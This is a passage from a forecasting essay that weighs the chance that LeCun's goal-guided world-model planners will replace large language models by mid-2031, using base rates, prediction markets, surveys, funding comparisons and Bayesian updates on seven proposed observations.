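In all three cases, the new design beat the old one at the old one's task within about two years. LeCun proposed his architecture in 2022, and four years later no goal-guided world model has beaten LLMs at programming, translation or anything else that people commonly use them for. The nearest case is in robotics, where RoboJEPA grasped and lifted objects more often than two vision-language-action models did, though the comparison was not on equal terms.

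A slow start doesn't prove that a design will fail. One of the first translation networks scored only about 17 on the English–French test, half the phrase-based program's score. LeCun's convolutional networks are a better example. He developed them in the late 1980s, but they took over image recognition only after 2012, when researchers had enough labelled images and fast enough processors. His planners may likewise need more robot data. But convolutional networks took more than 20 years to succeed, so their history is no reason to expect replacement by 2031.

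Two of these changes also concerned only the structure of the network, whereas LeCun wants to rearrange the whole system. The move away from phrase-based translation is a closer match. A phrase-based program searched for the sentence with the best weighted sum of several scores, much as LeCun's planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. But the networks that replaced these programs wrote the translation word by word with much less searching, which is the opposite of the change LeCun proposes.

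### A rough base rate

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post, estimates how soon to expect another advance as large as the transformer. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t. The chance that a successor appears within the next s years is then

P = s / (s + t)

If t is nine years, this gives a 25% chance within three years. More exactly, t is 9.5 years, from June 2017 to December 2026, which gives a chance of 4.5/14, or 32%, by mid-2031.

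That is only the chance that someone invents a successor. If the new design needs two years to replace language models, someone has to invent it by mid-2029, and the chance falls to 21%. LeCun's forecast also requires the successor to be a goal-guided system. If one in three possible successors is goal-guided, the chance that his forecast comes true is about 7%.

Astral Codex Ten would probably argue that a two-year delay is too long. ChatGPT arrived five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building bigger models, and they now have the computing power to scale up a new design quickly. With no delay, the estimate would be 11%.

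The result depends on what counts as the last big advance. Counting from 2024, when reasoning models appeared, would raise the 32% to 69%. But reasoning models are still LLMs, so an advance of that size wouldn't replace LLMs. The formula also doesn't account for LeCun's design, which already exists and which its supporters are waiting to see work. This is a reason to go somewhat above 7%, but going as high as 50% would take strong evidence about the design itself.

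Astral Codex Ten also argues that the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling LLMs still improves results, and that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had. That may describe today's companies well, but it doesn't fit what happened in 2017. Recurrent translation systems were still improving then, but transformers displaced them because they performed better and took less compute to train.

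### A wager that ends on 1 January 2027

Computer scientists Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a public bet on whether transformers will stay in the lead. It dates back to at least March 2022, when Rush created the code for its website, according to Ecosyste.ms' *transformers-bet*. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

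Rush was interested in a design called S4, which is closer to a recurrent network. In an October 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he called himself an optimist about scientific exploration but also said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." His reasons were mostly about the industry rather than which design was better. He said companies plan very large models years in advance, so they avoid major changes, and chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes other designs harder to try. According to TubeGraph's summary of a later podcast, Frankle points out that researchers proposed countless changes to the transformer in its early years, but companies still train something close to the original.

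With less than four weeks to go, Frankle will probably win. Forecasters on Metaculus (2024), answering nearly the same question, gave him a 90% chance in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, though only 19 people had taken part. Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, gave him just 64% in April 2026.

Hybrid models may explain some of the difference. A hybrid combines a transformer's attention layers, which can look back at any earlier token, with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of those tokens. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) notes that recurrent layers should in theory help a model keep track of a changing situation, and that hybrids can outperform pure transformers. The Chinese open model Qwen3.5 adopted a partly recurrent design in February 2026, according to Glukhov's *What Comes After LLMs?*. Rush has said that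 a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. The market's page has no similar rule for hybrids. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so the two men may have to settle the bet partly by guesswork.

Neither result would be much evidence for or against LeCun's forecast. RoboJEPA is a transformer, so Frankle could win even if planners had replaced LLMs. If every leading system were still an LLM but had some recurrent layers, Rush could win.

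### What do researchers and forecasters expect?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. The Decoder reported 475 participants, most of them academics. More than three-quarters of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Fortune (2025) reported this as support for LeCun's view.

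The survey supports only part of his forecast. Its question did not ask about a successor or a date, and someone could doubt that scaling is enough but still expect the missing pieces to be added to LLMs, as Demis Hassabis seems to. The survey is also old for this field. The accompanying report listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of AI systems at the time, and some LLMs have since matched the best conventional planning programs on formal problems.

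The survey's questions on embodied AI, which concern systems that act in the physical world, are closer to LeCun's present argument. Three-quarters of those who answered them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but AAAI (2025) warns that only 31% of participants chose to answer them. LeCun might object to the chapter's argument that watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act because the agent never gets to test what its own actions cause. V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of robot commands for the same reason.

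A newer forecasting question, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, stood at 44% in February 2026. This doesn't show that traders expect planners to replace LLMs, because the question counts a model as a transformer if it combines information from different parts of the input mostly through attention layers. An LLM with mostly recurrent layers would therefore be a "no", and a JEPA planner might well be a "yes".

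None of these questions is about whether goal-guided systems will replace LLMs. It would help to ask the same people that question at regular intervals. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that is already surveyed this way about AGI timelines. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and people with excellent forecasting records.

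### What does the money show?

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November 2026. That is nearly 870 times the $1.03 billion that AMI Labs has raised, but the comparison overstates Anthropic's advantage because it sets spending due over several years against money already raised.

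The gap shows what companies and investors expect, since companies don't sign contracts on this scale if they think their main product will be obsolete in five years. But they may also expect to use the same data centres for whatever replaces LLMs. LLMs also earn billions of dollars now, so an investor could sensibly fund them even while expecting a better design in the 2030s.

AMI Labs is at a much earlier stage. Sacra's *AMI Labs* describes a company that started with about ten people, planned to have 30 to 50 within six months, and treats sales as a goal for later years. Its investors include Toyota Ventures, Samsung and Nvidia. Nvidia also sells processors to LLM developers and offers its own world models, so its investment is not evidence that it expects LLMs to be replaced.

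Money can also keep a design in the lead. A company that spends hundreds of times more than its rival can hire more researchers, collect more data and run more experiments, and may well have the better product even if its rival has the better design. The hardware effect Rush describes adds to this advantage, but it hinders LeCun less than inventors of new network structures, because JEPAs are mostly transformers and run on the same processors as LLMs. A large laboratory that changed its mind could start training world models on its existing machines within weeks. Replacing its customers' software and the thousands of checkable tasks it has built for reinforcement learning would be harder.

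To find out whether large language models or systems that plan toward specified goals are better, researchers would have to give both the same budget. Nobody has yet done this on a large scale.

### Could LLMs invent their own successor?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

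Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

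- Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, once adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

Most of these methods rely on information from one company, so they are less independent than they look. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. The group's past forecasts have been decent but too optimistic about speed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

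If the new forecast is even roughly right, LLMs will not have hit the limit that LeCun expects, but automated researchers might still find something better to replace them. Using the base rate, if research ran at twice its old speed until mid-2031, the next 4.5 years would contain nine years' worth of progress, and the chance of a comparable new invention would rise from 32% to 49%. That assumes AI speeds up the search for new designs as much as the improvement of existing ones, which METR did not measure. There are early signs that AI can help with design as well. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* discusses Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs and has improved parts of Gemini.

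LeCun could then be right about when LLMs are replaced, though for a reason he rejects. But automated researchers would adopt whatever design scored best in their experiments, and that might not be a planner with a world model. So faster research should raise the chance that something replaces LLMs more than it raises the chance that LeCun's design does.

### How one observation changes the estimate

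An observation is useful if it is much more likely under one forecast than the other. Suppose someone gives replacement by goal-guided systems a 20% chance by mid-2031, or odds of 1 to 4. This is well above the 7% base rate and allows for faster research and LeCun's existing design.

Now suppose a robot passes a demanding test of hierarchical planning. The forecaster had thought this 45% likely if replacement was coming and 15% likely if it wasn't, so it is three times likelier under replacement. The odds triple:

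1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 mean a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who started at 7% would reach only 18%.

A forecaster who would raise the estimate if a robot succeeded has to lower it a little if the deadline passes and none has. The chance of that failure is 55% if language models will be replaced and 85% if they won't, so the odds of replacement would fall to about 0.16, and the estimate from 20% to 14%.

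Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A better world model might pass two robot tests in the same month, and either result alone might triple the odds of replacement. The second result is much less surprising after the first, so it should raise the odds by less. If it raised them by a factor of only 1.5, the estimate would go from 20% to 43% after the first test and to 53% after the second. Tripling the odds both times would put it at 69%.

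### Seven things to watch for

The percentages below are rough judgements, and readers may want to substitute their own. "Replaced" means that goal-guided systems have taken the place of LLMs by mid-2031.

| Observation | Visible by the end of | Chance if LLMs are replaced | Chance if they aren't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With equal robot data and computation, a world-model planner beats a vision-language-action model by 10 percentage points on 20 unfamiliar tasks | 2027 | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 for |
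| A real robot that chooses its own subgoals completes 80% of half-hour tasks in buildings it has never seen | 2028 | 45% | 15% | 3 to 1 for |
| A system whose planner chooses the actions leads an independent ranking for programming or office work | 2029 | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for |
| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google puts a planner with a learned world model in charge of its main general product | 2029 | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 for |
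| The best LLM gains less than 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a year when the largest training run at least triples | 2028 | 30% | 15% | 2 to 1 for |
| An LLM-based robot clears the table and loads the dishwasher in 90% of attempts across 50 unfamiliar homes | 2028 | 20% | 40% | 2 to 1 against |
| Clients accept 80% of the week-long office projects they give to LLM agents, with no automatic checker | 2028 | 35% | 70% | 2 to 1 against |

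A fairer version of the RoboJEPA comparison would give both systems equal robot data and computation. The computation should include pretraining, since one system starts with a language model and the other with a video encoder. The comparison should also count the time each robot takes to decide, because RoboJEPA needed several seconds per plan. Even a clear win for the planner would only double the odds of replacement, since planners could replace LLMs in robotics without replacing them elsewhere.

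**Half-hour tasks** would test H-JEPA, the part of LeCun's design that has so far been tried mainly in simulation. A person should specify only the final result, without the intermediate images that V-JEPA 2 needed. The upper levels would then have to plan the intermediate steps, such as having the robot empty a cupboard before moving it.

A planner that outperformed LLMs at programming or office work would be one of the strongest signs of replacement, because LLMs already do that work. Such a lead could be slow to appear even if LeCun is right. According to Sacra, AMI Labs designs its system for prediction, planning and control, not for open-ended conversation, so another company may have to build the first planner that competes with LLMs at these tasks.

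A leading laboratory making a planner its main product would be even stronger evidence, because a company with a great deal invested in LLMs would have decided to demote them. The planner must make the decisions, so an LLM that consults a world model would not count, nor would a switch to hybrid layers or diffusion.

**A stall despite more computation.** The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so an annual gain of less than 4 would be a sharp break. The stall counts only if computation is still growing, because progress could stop for several reasons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists three: further scaling could become too expensive, the supply of suitable training data could fall behind, or the present method could reach its ceiling. Only a ceiling would clearly support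 LeCun's case. It could arise if models that learn from human concepts are unable to form new ones from raw data. A shortage of text would help his case a little, because his planners could learn from video, which is plentiful, but a shortage of money or electricity would hold back his planners too.

A stall in LLM progress gets a ratio of only 2 to 1, because they could stop improving without anything overtaking them. Passenger aircraft have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, and airlines still use them.

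LeCun cites loading a dishwasher as an example of what AI can't do. If a robot built on a language model could do it in unfamiliar homes, that would undermine his claim that LLMs are useless for the physical world. LLMs could still be replaced, since a planner might do the same job better or more cheaply.

If clients were happy with the week-long office projects that LLM agents completed, even when no program could check the work, planning systems would have much less room to enter the market. Clients should judge the work a few weeks after delivery, when they have had time to find the mistakes.

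### Evidence that separates the forecasts poorly

Much of the evidence people cite in this debate should hardly change the estimate. The most common example is LLMs' rising benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, notes that people on both sides expect those gains to continue. Evidence on whether the gains carry over to new tasks would be more useful, which is why several of the tests above use unfamiliar homes, buildings or objects.

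News of a better network design would not change the estimate much either. According to Dubach, Sam Altman has told students that he expects a new architecture that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. If the head of OpenAI expects such a design, its arrival can't be strong evidence against the company's approach.

Both sides should also expect JEPAs to improve. RoboJEPA's scaling law predicts lower errors with more computation, so another larger model that fits the curve would add little evidence. A model with errors higher or lower than the curve predicts would be more informative.

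Slower growth in METR's time horizons would be weak evidence for replacement unless the slowdown were severe, because even some people who expect LLMs to reach human level have predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

A financial crash could easily mislead people into thinking that LLMs were being replaced. In June 2026, LeCun warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He may be right, but a company can go bankrupt selling the best technology available if it charges less than the technology costs to run. Customers would keep using LLMs at a higher price or from a surviving supplier, and AMI Labs, which has no product to sell, would have to raise its next funding round from the same frightened investors.
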